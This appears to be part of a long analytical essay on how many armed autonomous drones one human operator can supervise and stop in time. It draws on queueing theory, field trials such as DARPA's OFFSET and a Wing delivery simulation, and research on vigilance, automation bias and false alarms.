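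Each level had only three people, so one unusual person could change a level's result considerably. The three mean waits pool all four levels and both sessions, so they aren't specific to any one design. The waits also varied widely, and the standard deviation of the unnoticed time was 239.7 seconds, nearly as large as the mean. Overall, the level of automation made no statistically significant difference to unnoticed time, so the ranking of the designs is uncertain.

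The simulation ran several times faster than real time to fit a strike lasting hours into 30 minutes. Problems therefore came faster than they would in a real strike, so the waits in seconds do not apply to one. It is also unclear from the paper whether the means are for single waits or for totals over a session, so 263.7 seconds cannot be taken as the time a faulty drone would typically go unnoticed.

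The share of time counted as unnoticed may also be too large. The researchers counted time as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. The software could track the mouse but not the operator's thoughts, so it would have recorded someone who had seen the problem and was thinking about it as having missed it. On the other hand, the operators had only four drones each and knew the researchers were testing them, so they may have noticed problems sooner than they would in real use.

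The experiment gives good reason to think the original formula is far too optimistic, but weaker grounds for any particular discount. Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the results to other domains, because the number of plan changes alone had such a large effect on waiting times. The study also measured delays rather than how many wrong shots operators failed to veto, which is the figure that matters most for remote shutdown.

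### A queue of units and one operator

The share of waiting that comes from the queue can be calculated without an experiment. In an illustrative case, each unit runs for an average of 600 seconds before it calls for the operator, and each call takes an average of 30 seconds. Fan-out is then 600/30 + 1 = 21 units.

Engineers have long used the same model for a mechanic who looks after a row of machines. *Basic Queueing Theory* (Sztrik, 2016) lists it as the M/M/1/n/n queue. One operator serves N units and takes their calls in the order they arrive. Running times and handling times both follow an exponential distribution, in which most are shorter than average and a few are much longer. The source of calls is finite, because a unit that is already waiting cannot call again.

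Let r be handling time divided by running time, here 30/600 = 0.05. The chance that the operator is free at any given moment is

*p₀ = 1/(1 + Nr + N(N − 1)r² + … + N!rᴺ)*

For four units, the sum in the denominator is 1 + 0.2 + 0.03 + 0.003 + 0.00015 = 1.23315, so the operator is free 81.1% of the time and busy 18.9%. Each call takes 30 seconds, so the operator finishes one every 158.7 seconds. Each of the four units therefore completes a cycle of running, waiting and getting help every 4 × 158.7 = 634.7 seconds. Subtracting 600 seconds of running and 30 of help leaves an average wait of 4.7 seconds.

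The table gives the results for other numbers of units. The last column shows how many calls wait longer than 12 seconds, the limit in the worked example.

| Units | Operator busy | Mean wait | Calls that wait more than 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1 s | 3% |
| 4 | 19% | 5 s | 10% |
| 7 | 33% | 11 s | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 19 s | 32% |
| 15 | 67% | 42 s | 53% |
| 20 | 84% | 83 s | 74% |
| 21 | 87% | 95 s | 78% |

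With ten units, the average wait of 19 seconds is already longer than the margin, although the operator is idle more than half the time. The operator still answers about two calls in three soon enough, because many arrive when no other unit is waiting. With 21 units, the number given by the fan-out calculation, the operator answers nearly four calls in five too late.

Many stops can also come too late even when the mean wait is within the margin. With seven units, the mean wait is 11 seconds, just inside the margin, but a fifth of faults wait too long. Even with four units and a mean wait of 5 seconds, about one fault in ten does. Anyone using this kind of calculation should therefore first decide what share of late stops is tolerable. If the limit is 5%, the operator in this example can supervise two units, since a third would raise the share to 6.5%.

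The queue also provides the wait time needed for the corrected fan-out equation. Because wait time depends on the number of units, an operator can serve a given number only if the equation, using the wait for that number, gives a result at least as large. With 11 units, the mean wait is 22.8 seconds and the equation gives 600/(30 + 22.8) + 1 = 12.4, which is enough. With 12 units, the wait rises to 26.7 seconds and the equation gives 11.6, which is too few. The corrected maximum is therefore 11 units, about half the original 21, even if the operator misses no calls. The average wait at 11 units is still nearly twice the 12-second margin, because both forms of the equation measure whether the units keep working and include no deadline.

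All these figures rest on some assumptions that favour the operator. The model assumes the operator sees every call as soon as it reaches the front of the queue and loses no time switching between units. The worked example allows 15 seconds for noticing a fault, but an operator absorbed in another case may take longer. The model also treats calls as independent, so it leaves out any cause that makes several units call at once.

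Assuming exponential handling times may overstate or understate the waits. Virtamo's *The M/G/1/ queue* gives a formula for a similar queue with an unlimited number of callers. The mean wait in that queue is proportional to (1 + C²)/2, where C is the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its mean. For exponential times, C is 1. If every call took exactly 30 seconds, C would be 0 and waits would be half as long. If the standard deviation were twice the mean, waits would be two and a half times as long. Units can therefore wait much longer than the average handling time suggests when most cases are routine but an occasional one is very hard.

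### If an urgent alarm can interrupt

In the calculation so far, a dangerous fault waits its turn behind routine calls, such as a request for a new route. A sensible operator would deal with the fault first. Suppose one call in ten is urgent and the operator always interrupts routine work for it. Urgent calls then wait only behind other urgent calls. With ten units, their average wait falls from 19 seconds to between one and two seconds, and only about 3% wait longer than 12 seconds. The total amount of work is the same, so routine calls take longer to finish, but only by about two seconds on average.

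This is a very large improvement with a small drawback, and any realistic design for supervising weapons should include it. But it depends on something that can tell urgent calls from routine ones. A drone that has mistaken a bus for a truck raises no alarm, so its error waits in the ordinary queue or never enters the queue.

Interruptions also take time that the calculation leaves out, because the operator has to understand the new situation and afterwards remember how far the interrupted case had progressed. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure this reorientation time but could not separate it from the rest of the interaction time, because mouse movements do not show when a person has understood a new problem. If reorientation took 10 seconds, it would use up most of the 12-second margin even with nothing ahead in the queue.

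Letting urgent calls interrupt others helps less as more of the calls become urgent, and doesn't help at all when all of them are. If a second possible wrong attack begins while the operator is still judging the first, one of them has to wait, and the operator has to choose which before understanding either.

### Why 70% is a warning level

Utilisation is the share of working time an operator spends on tasks. Cummings and Mitchell report that several studies found operators perform significantly worse when utilisation exceeds 70%. One of those studies was a trial in which operators retargeted missiles in flight. Designers have since used 70% as a rule of thumb for the point at which an operator has too much work.

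Queueing theory gives one reason to expect trouble somewhere in that region. For a queue with an unlimited number of callers, Virtamo's *The M/M/∗/ queue* gives the mean wait as ρ/(1 − ρ) times the mean handling time, where ρ is utilisation. With calls of 30 seconds, the mean wait is 30 seconds at 50% utilisation, 70 seconds at 70%, 120 seconds at 80% and 270 seconds at 90%. Waits are shorter in a small team because units that are already waiting cannot call again. The 20 units in the table wait 83 seconds on average, where this formula would give 159. In both cases, an operator near the limit has little free time to clear a backlog, so each additional unit lengthens the wait by more than the one before.

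The formula has no threshold at 70%. The other reason for the warning level is that busy people pay attention less well. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that lapses in the operator's attention made vehicles wait longer when utilisation was high. When they added this relation to a simulation of one operator with several vehicles, it reproduced the experimental data more accurately and made better predictions for other teams. A plain queue model, which assumes the operator works equally well at 20% and 90% utilisation, therefore underestimates waits when utilisation is high.

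A remote stop can be unreliable even when the operator is busy less than 70% of the time. In the example, 15 units keep the operator busy 67% of the time, but the average wait is 42 seconds and more than half the calls wait too long. The threshold is useful for identifying teams that are too large, but staying below it is weak evidence that a team is small enough. Utilisation is also an average over a period, so an operator who is busy 40% of the time over an hour may still be overwhelmed for five minutes of it.

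*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots with occasional human help, uses tests with one robot to estimate how busy a single operator would be with ten. The estimates range from 8.5 to 30.8%, depending on the task, but the paper notes that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". It proposes pausing any robot that needs help and queuing it while the others continue. This works because a paused robot does no harm. Supervisors of armed units can do the same only if a unit in trouble stops by itself, in which case stopping it no longer depends on the operator.

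## What trials with real operators found

Queueing models rely on assumptions about how fast people notice problems and how long they take to deal with them. Researchers have measured some of these times in trials with anything from two drones to more than a hundred robots. Most of these trials studied how operators assign tasks, so a good result doesn't show how many faulty units the same operator could have stopped.

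### Twelve missiles, but not sixteen

In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain published a trial in which 42 US Navy personnel each worked alone, using a two-screen simulation to supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. They had to redirect missiles to urgent targets while handling secondary tasks of varying difficulty.

With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance. They also had worse situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Twelve was the largest number tested that people could handle, but nobody tried 13, 14 or 15. Cummings and Guerlain noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers, who do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

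Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) explain in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* why operators could handle so many missiles. They divide drone control into an inner loop that keeps the drone flying, a middle loop that steers it along a route, and an outer loop of decisions about targets and sensors. The missiles in the trial, a version of the Tomahawk, ran the first two loops automatically, so the operator only had to decide which missile should go where.

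Redirecting a missile is much like stopping one, since the operator has to pick one missile out of many and send it a command before it is too late. But in this trial, operators sent the command in response to a new target and did not have to notice that a missile was heading for the wrong place. The trial therefore did not test whether an operator could stop a faulty missile in time.

In the same review, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues collected lower numbers from other researchers. Dixon and colleagues concluded that one person could fully control one small drone, including its camera, and perhaps two if the automation was reliable. Ruff and colleagues tested up to four drones and got the best results with management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Lewis and colleagues put the limit at eight for munitions that would find targets and divide up the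 work by themselves, which no munition in service could do at the time. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues doubted that these numbers were meaningfully comparable, because the researchers meant different things by "control" and left different amounts of work to the machine.

Of the studies in the review, the one by Dunlap and colleagues comes closest to addressing wrong attacks. Operators supervised four, six or eight armed drones that proposed their own plans, which the operator could accept, reject or replace. The proposals were usually correct, and in one experiment the operators got used to accepting them. At the higher levels of automation, the drones then destroyed more things that were not targets. The operators let these wrong attacks through even though the drones requested approval before acting, an advantage that a person on the loop does not have. The final design limited each operator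 to four drones.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The figure of 100 robots per person comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. Its teams took swarms of small, cheap robots to mock towns where the US Army trains for urban fighting. The sixth and last field exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

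Their team fielded up to 139 aerial and 44 ground robots in this exercise, plus virtual robots that took the same commands. The "swarm commander" wore a virtual reality headset that showed the robots in a model of the town. The commander used menus to choose tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software could then pick suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. The team had written mission plans in advance, and the commander started each phase with a signal. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams comparing the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

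In most shifts the commander was the only person directing the swarm, but other people supported the work. Safety spotters watched the robots in the field, and a crew changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Another person looked after the software that relayed the commands, and the team leader told the commander what to do next. When simulated enemies "neutralised" drones, someone with a Bluetooth device walked through the launch area to revive them. Counting everyone involved would give far fewer robots per person, though battery crews don't help anyone notice a wrong target.

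Printed tags represented people, bombs and buildings of interest. A robot's camera read the tag and the software looked up its meaning, so the robots rarely had to identify objects by their appearance. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real image recognition could make more errors and might increase the commander's workload. They also report that live video had been of little use outdoors in earlier exercises, because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact. With a weapon, video may be an operator's only way to see that the target is wrong.

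Two people took turns as commander. Both had been on the team since the programme began in 2017, had helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Using such experienced commanders made sense for an expensive experiment with immature equipment, but an ordinary soldier with a few weeks of training might do considerably worse.

#### What "overload in 3.2%" means

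Adams and colleagues measured workload. Software used the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room, to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates reached that level. They report this as 3.2%, although those counts give 3.1%.

Four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual robots, because it was raining. The busiest period was on 16 November, when the team wanted to impress visitors by having as many robots moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, the commander sent out 74 different robots, many of them several times, and 16.2% of the workload estimates were in the overload range. Anyone setting a span of control should give more weight to those 35 minutes than to the average, since an attack is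 likely to be busy too.

The estimates are fairly rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised a single aircraft. This is a serious gap because the job is largely visual. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and stress appears to have inflated the estimates of physical effort.

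The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November. Hardly any real robots were moving at the time, but the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get virtual robots to accept orders. During the shift with the largest fleet, the one commander the team measured was never overloaded. The team had assembled 140 real robots and 50 virtual ones for that shift, of which 110 went out, and both commanders worked side by side, each responsible for half of the team's area. Workload in this exercise seems to have depended more on what was going wrong than on how many robots there were.

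In the worked example, a drone reaches the wrong target one minute after its fault begins. An operator who is overloaded for four minutes could therefore miss several such faults, even if the workload is normal for the rest of the day.

#### When drones fell out of the sky

Through a menu, the commander could order a single robot to stop or to return to the launch area, and used these commands mainly to sort out robots that were blocking one another. Nobody deliberately put a faulty robot in the swarm to measure how long the commander would take to stop it, though an accident on 17 November came close to such a test.

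At 13:31, in the strongest gusts the team had ever flown in, the commander launched a mission plan. Almost immediately, drones of one older model, the 3DR Solo, began to fall out of the sky. The commander's display was not updating the robots' positions, and the commander could not issue commands until the updates resumed. Meanwhile, team members were asking for a recall. The commander began ordering all the Solos home at 13:37, about six minutes after launch.

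These drones were unarmed, and their failure was obvious to the people outside. The operator knew something was wrong and wanted to act, but lost six minutes because of the interface. Sending the command took nearly all the time between fault and halt, with little spent on noticing and judging the problem. This is a single incident with experimental equipment, but it is some of the best evidence on how a real recall of many drones can go wrong.

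On another occasion, the position data fell at least 30 seconds behind, and the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. A delay that long would use up the 12-second margin in the worked example before the operator had done anything.

Both commanders also found it hard work to select particular robots instead of leaving the choice to the software. One described feeling "red lined" when this went on for long. During an early shift that mixed real and virtual robots, that commander had to pick out only the virtual drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety spotters. Directing a hundred robots was manageable because the commander rarely had to think about any one of them. Stopping a single drone that has picked the wrong target requires the kind of selection the commanders found most demanding.

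"Yes!" is a fair answer to whether a trained expert, with a crew in the field, can direct 100 largely self-sufficient robots through a mission, but it doesn't show that one operator can safely supervise 100 armed drones.

### What happens when the number suddenly changes

The number of units an operator supervises can change from one minute to the next when drones crash, reinforcements arrive, or a colleague's screen fails and somebody has to take over. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the operator's workload. They recruited 34 people online, who worked alone and could not control the drones.

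Each person watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone disappeared. The viewer then had to say what colour it had been and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7. One group of 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. A second group of 18 saw between 8 and 24, with changes of up to 16.

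Small changes in the number of drones made little difference to how often people got the colour right, but they affected how hard the task felt. Compared with when the number had stayed the same, people usually rated a given number of drones as equally hard or easier after a small increase. After a small decrease, they rated it as equally hard or harder. Hunt and colleagues call this a "workload residue", meaning that someone who has just struggled with 14 drones still feels some of the strain with 12.

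The pattern reversed when the number of drones changed by eight or more. Differences in reported workload faded, while accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease. An operator who suddenly takes over a colleague's eight drones may therefore do worse than one who has been watching the same total for a while, yet report no more strain. If this carries over to real operators, asking them whether they are coping is a poor way to check that a handover is safe.

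The effects are modest, and Hunt and colleagues did not test the patterns in their averages for statistical significance. Viewers also knew that a drone would vanish in every clip, which made the task easier than real supervision, where a supervisor of weapons may wait weeks without seeing a fault. The experiment had no stop command, so it covers only the first step of a remote stop, which is noticing that something has changed.

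Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually and removing them in larger steps. Adding them gradually is easy when launching a mission but harder when a colleague's station fails, so a sensible limit for normal operation would leave room for the units an operator might have to take over.

### How quickly operators noticed faults

Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often report a missing drone automatically. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, measured how much such reports help. They also timed fault detection, which few other trials have done. In their first study, five experienced military drone operators each worked alone in a simulated control room and monitored the technical condition of several drones.

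At first the operators had to compare 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist, one drone at a time. Supervising just five drones this way was exhausting. Checking one drone took five minutes, and operators took three minutes on average to notice that a drone had left its route. The researchers then put all the drones on the screen at once and had the software mark each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. Operators now noticed a fault after five seconds on average, even with ten drones. When the researchers added an alert for leaving the route, operators also noticed this after five seconds on average, down from three minutes.

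With these aids, operators managed 15 to 17 drones, though with one version of the display they reported feeling that they were losing control when the 17th was added. The same five people took part in every round, with at least a month between rounds. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement, but it can hardly explain a drop from three minutes to five seconds.

Noticing a fault in five seconds would make remote shutdown much more practical, since the worked example allows 15. But the alerts depended on abnormal readings, which a drone that had mistaken a bus for an army truck would not produce. The manual version of the task is probably a better guide to how quickly operators would notice that kind of fault.

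Operators took about 13 minutes on average to find the cause of a fault, much longer than they took to notice it. After the researchers added graphs showing how each reading had changed, operators found the cause within five minutes in 95% of cases, but they managed only ten drones because they spent more time investigating. A better display can evidently reduce the number of units a person can supervise by giving them a reason to look at each one more carefully, which might be a worthwhile tradeoff for weapons.

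The number fell sharply when operators had to use the drones as well as monitor them. In a second study, ten experienced operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven gave up before the end. Later, single operators with better tools managed three drones all watching the same building, but they felt lost with four, and some ignored the fourth. Porat and colleagues concluded that one experienced person can supervise the health of up to 15 drones but control no more than three.

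#### Two jobs or five vehicles

Porat and colleagues also ran a small study with ground robots that patrolled a border fence at 7 km/h. Operators had to spot obstacles in the robot's way and hazards on the fence, with about 100 events in an hour. The researchers compared three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time to spot a hazard on the fence | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| One person watches the fence, another drives | 3 s | 2% |
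| One person watches and drives | 9 s | 5% |
| One person watches the cameras of five robots and drives none | 4.5 s | 3% |

Adding a second job tripled the time to spot a hazard, while adding four more robots increased it by only half. In the extra six seconds, even this slow robot would travel about 12 metres. Only three people took part in each of the last two arrangements, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between the two is large.

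This was also one of the few trials in which someone had to stop a vehicle because of something they saw. In two-person teams, the observer had to tell the driver about a hazard before the driver stopped the robot, which caused delays. Dividing monitoring and stopping between two people can therefore lose some of the time it saves. Giving the observer a stop button would be an obvious remedy, but Porat and colleagues did not test one.

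### Supervising many civil aircraft

Companies that want to fly air taxis and delivery drones care about the ratio of people to aircraft, as armies do, and much of the recent research comes from civil aviation. NASA sponsors the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group, formerly called the m:N Working Group after the ratio of m people to N aircraft. According to Unmanned Airspace's *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?*, one of the group's first aims was to find the ideal or smallest number of operators.

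Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, report the working group's view that workload depends on how many exceptions need a person's attention, not on the number of aircraft as such. Adding aircraft adds little work if they seldom need help, but much more if each one needs regular attention.

In one simulation, twelve licensed pilots, who averaged about 5,000 flying hours each, supervised either 4 or 12 air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. They had to request clearance from air traffic controllers for each flight to pass through several zones. With 12 aircraft, the pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale. Mistakes such as using the wrong call sign were common even with four.

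Saephan and Sadler then put the measured length of the radio calls, about 14 seconds, into a queueing model. It gave an average wait of 6 seconds with 4 aircraft and 56 seconds with 12. With 7 aircraft, the wait passed the 12-second margin in the worked example, even though the pilot was busy only 48% of the time. The real waits might be longer, because the model allows no time for switching between calls. Nobody had to deal with a faulty aircraft, but the results show that a short, routine task can delay everything else when it comes up often enough.

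At NASA's Langley Research Center, researchers asked operators about displays for supervising several drones. Aerospace America reports that when the researchers scaled up mock-ups to ten vehicles, the operators worried about the amount of information. The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface. A consultant who heard the presentation took four as the first practical limit, which seems to go beyond the evidence, since it was largely operators' opinions about static pictures. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, was more careful and said the limit depends on what the operator is asked to do.

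Other tests still give each operator only a few vehicles. In a simulation by NASA and the air-taxi company Wisk, one person supervised three autonomous aircraft. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists communication response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload among the measures. Response times and delays are more useful than workload for judging a remote stop, since a person can feel comfortable and still respond late.

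#### Ninety delivery drones and one line of weather

In a civil trial, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, had six pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas for an hour at a time. One session had about 30 drones in the air, and the other had about 90 in the first week of the trial and 62 in the second, a difference the researchers couldn't explain. The pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and could pause the whole operation, while the drones handled everything else.

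The pilots' workload did not differ significantly between the sessions and mostly stayed in the normal range. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues say that this debunks the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. That is too strong a conclusion from six people who all worked for the company and did the session with more drones second, after they had practised. But the basic finding is plausible, because a pilot who watches the airspace rather than the individual drones has much the same job with 90 drones as with 30.

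Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess reached a similar conclusion with a computer model of a pilot supervising a large delivery fleet. The number of aircraft had a small effect on workload, and changes in workload appeared to come from the visual and mental demands of the task. The result adds only limited support to the trial because it is a calculation and comes from the same university, Oregon State.

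One part of the Wing trial tested a kind of stop. Towards the end of each session, the experimenters replaced the weather report on the screen with one that showed high winds or low cloud, and the pilots were supposed to pause operations. Although the pilots knew roughly when to expect an update, they often took some time to notice it, and a few had still not paused when the experimenters questioned them, about two minutes or more after the change.

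The new weather report was easy to miss because it was a line of coded text in the corner of a screen, and Wing's pilots normally use other weather tools. Pausing the fleet was also less urgent than stopping a weapon. Still, some of these trained pilots missed the report even though they had a normal workload, good situation awareness and a single button that would have paused every drone. The number of drones made little difference to whether they missed it. A normal workload score is therefore weak evidence that an operator will send a stop in time.

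### Why 4, 12 and 100 can all be right

The figures from these trials are compatible because the operators were doing different jobs. In the trials that ended at three or four drones, people had to follow video, judge targets or approve plans for each drone. The Navy operators with 12 missiles only had to choose which missile to redirect. The commander at Fort Campbell gave orders to groups. On 16 November, the opening plan consisted of eight tactics for a fleet of 91 robots, so the commander had eight things to keep track of.

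The fan-out formula gives all three numbers for the same operator if the units need help at different rates. The table assumes, for illustration, that each intervention takes 30 seconds. The last column uses the same queueing model as before.

| Maximum units by the formula | Time a unit runs before it needs help | Average wait for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 s | 31 s |
| 12 | 330 s (5.5 minutes) | 68 s |
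| 100 | 2,970 s (49.5 minutes) | 226 s |

One operator can supervise 100 units if each runs for almost 50 minutes without help. But a unit that needs help waits nearly four minutes on average, because the operator is almost always busy with another. This wait, like the other two, is longer than the 12-second margin.

Counting groups instead of individual drones also stops working when a single drone goes wrong. A better starting point then is three or four drones, rather than 100, because the lower figures come from trials in which people had to look at what each drone was doing. Even those trials did not measure how often the operator stopped a wrong attack in time, so their results can be used to rule out a number as too high but not to confirm that a number is low enough.

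### Practice in late 2026

Ukraine's multi-drone control divides the work between operator and machine by stage of flight. One operator directs several drones on the way, when little can go wrong quickly, and takes manual control at the end of the mission. This avoids much of the difficulty of supervising many drones, because during the attack the operator flies only one and watches its target.

However, the drones then have to attack one at a time. If the final approach takes 30 seconds of manual flying, again an illustrative figure, four drones that arrive together need two minutes, and the last one waits for a minute and a half. That is safe as long as the waiting drones circle and don't attack by themselves. The arrangement also needs a working radio link close to the target, where jamming is often worst. In the drones that Valle describes, software takes over for the final approach instead.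 One operator could release several of those in quick succession, but could not supervise their attacks.

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which began as a prize competition in January 2026, is meant to let a commander direct larger numbers of vehicles. The commander states in plain language what the vehicles should achieve, and software turns the order into tasks for each one. This should make tasking faster than it was with the menus at Fort Campbell, and an order for every vehicle to stop is about as easy to say as any other.

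An order to stop one drone is harder to phrase. A commander who sees on video that a drone is diving at a bus may not know which drone it is, and would naturally say "stop the one attacking the bus". But if the software has classified the bus as an army truck, its list won't include a bus, so the commander needs a way to select the drone directly and has only a few seconds to find it.

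## Whether the operator notices the fault

The worked example allows the operator 15 seconds to notice a fault, which may be optimistic. In the experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, drones spent most of their waiting time waiting for operators to notice that they needed help, although each operator supervised only four. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the Second World War, and many occur even when people have plenty of time.

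### Long watches and rare faults

The psychologist Norman Mackworth found that wartime radar operators detected less the longer they watched, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. In an experiment he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

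Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the vigilance decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but say that its cause is still a central question after more than 75 years. According to overload theories, watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites evidence that the decline is steeper when the task is more demanding. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes an experiment in which accuracy fell more over time when people had to remember where things were. According to underload theories, the task is so monotonous that people respond automatically or start thinking about something else. Both explanations may be right for different tasks, and a weapons supervisor's job can be demanding and monotonous at once.

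Laboratory experiments are a rough guide to how well people keep watch in real jobs. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the first 75 years of this research, acknowledges that many of the experiments are rather unrealistic. Mackworth's volunteers saw a signal every two and a half minutes on average, far more often than a weapons supervisor would see a fault.

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, a task much like checking luggage at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They got used to answering "no" and gave up searching sooner, even though the tools were no harder to see.

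Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. When they let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that in harder searches, closer to real baggage screening, people still failed to see many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. The distinction may not matter much for a remote stop, because an operator who realises the mistake after the drone has dived cannot correct it.

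The 30% miss rate in Wolfe's experiment shouldn't be applied to weapons supervisors, because their displays and tasks are different. But if one engagement in 1,000 involves a fault, faults are ten times rarer than the rarest tools in that experiment.

### Losing track while the software works

To recognise a fault, an operator has to know what the unit should be doing, and that knowledge fades when software makes the decisions. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which a computer advised people or decided for them. When the computer failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make their next decision than people who had been deciding for themselves. Those who had left everything to the computer also understood the situation less well, which Endsley and Kiris attributed to the change from actively working to passively watching.

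Hawley describes the same problem in air defence. Operators of an automated system have less to do from moment to moment but more indications to monitor. When something abnormal happens, they are slower to detect it and take longer to regain control. Over months they also lose skills they no longer practise.

Operators are more likely to miss a fault when the machine performs steadily. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software monitored the engines. They also had to catch any engine fault that the software missed. They caught 82% of the software's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed the same. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures, so other work was part of the problem. However, the sessions were short, and the software failed far more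 often than any army would accept in a weapon.

### Taking the machine's word for it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An operator may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert, or may act on the machine's incorrect advice. The first error matters more for a remote stop, since a unit that has misidentified its target usually raises no alert.

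In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. The aid was highly reliable, but the students knew it was not perfect. When the aid did not signal an event that was visible on the instruments, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

Military studies have concentrated on wrong advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

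People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice in 20% of cases. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to a little knowledge making people overconfident in AI. A short introductory course could therefore make a new operator trust AI more at first.

But switching is sometimes reasonable, because someone who can hardly do a task has good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, people correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of who defers too much.

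Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the survey group.

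That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the effect of training. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct during practice against 52% for the public. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in skill, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. They also could not test whether cadets would notice a problem that the AI had not mentioned.

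Less reassuringly, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The researchers present this as good calibration. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often. Operators will receive a similar assurance about every weapon they are given.

### One real alarm in 22

An alarm might help an inattentive operator notice a fault. As an illustration, suppose that one engagement in 1,000 involves a fault, and that an alarm catches 95% of faults but also goes off in 2% of engagements without one. The table applies these figures to 100,000 engagements.

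| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, or about one in 22. There are 999 sound engagements for every faulty one, so even the alarm's small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If designers cut the false alarms twentyfold, to 0.1% of sound engagements, about half of all alarms would still be false.

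Operators would therefore learn to distrust the alarm. About half would get at least 15 false alarms before the first real one, and one in ten would get at least 50. If they took 30 seconds to judge each alarm, they would spend about 11 minutes on alarms for each real fault.

In experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in 1995, most people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. Here one alarm in 22 is true, so an operator who did the same, and could not tell real alarms from false ones, would act on one in 22. The alarm would catch 95 of the 100 faults, but the operator would stop about four. This behaviour is understandable, because most of the alarms the operator ignored would be false.

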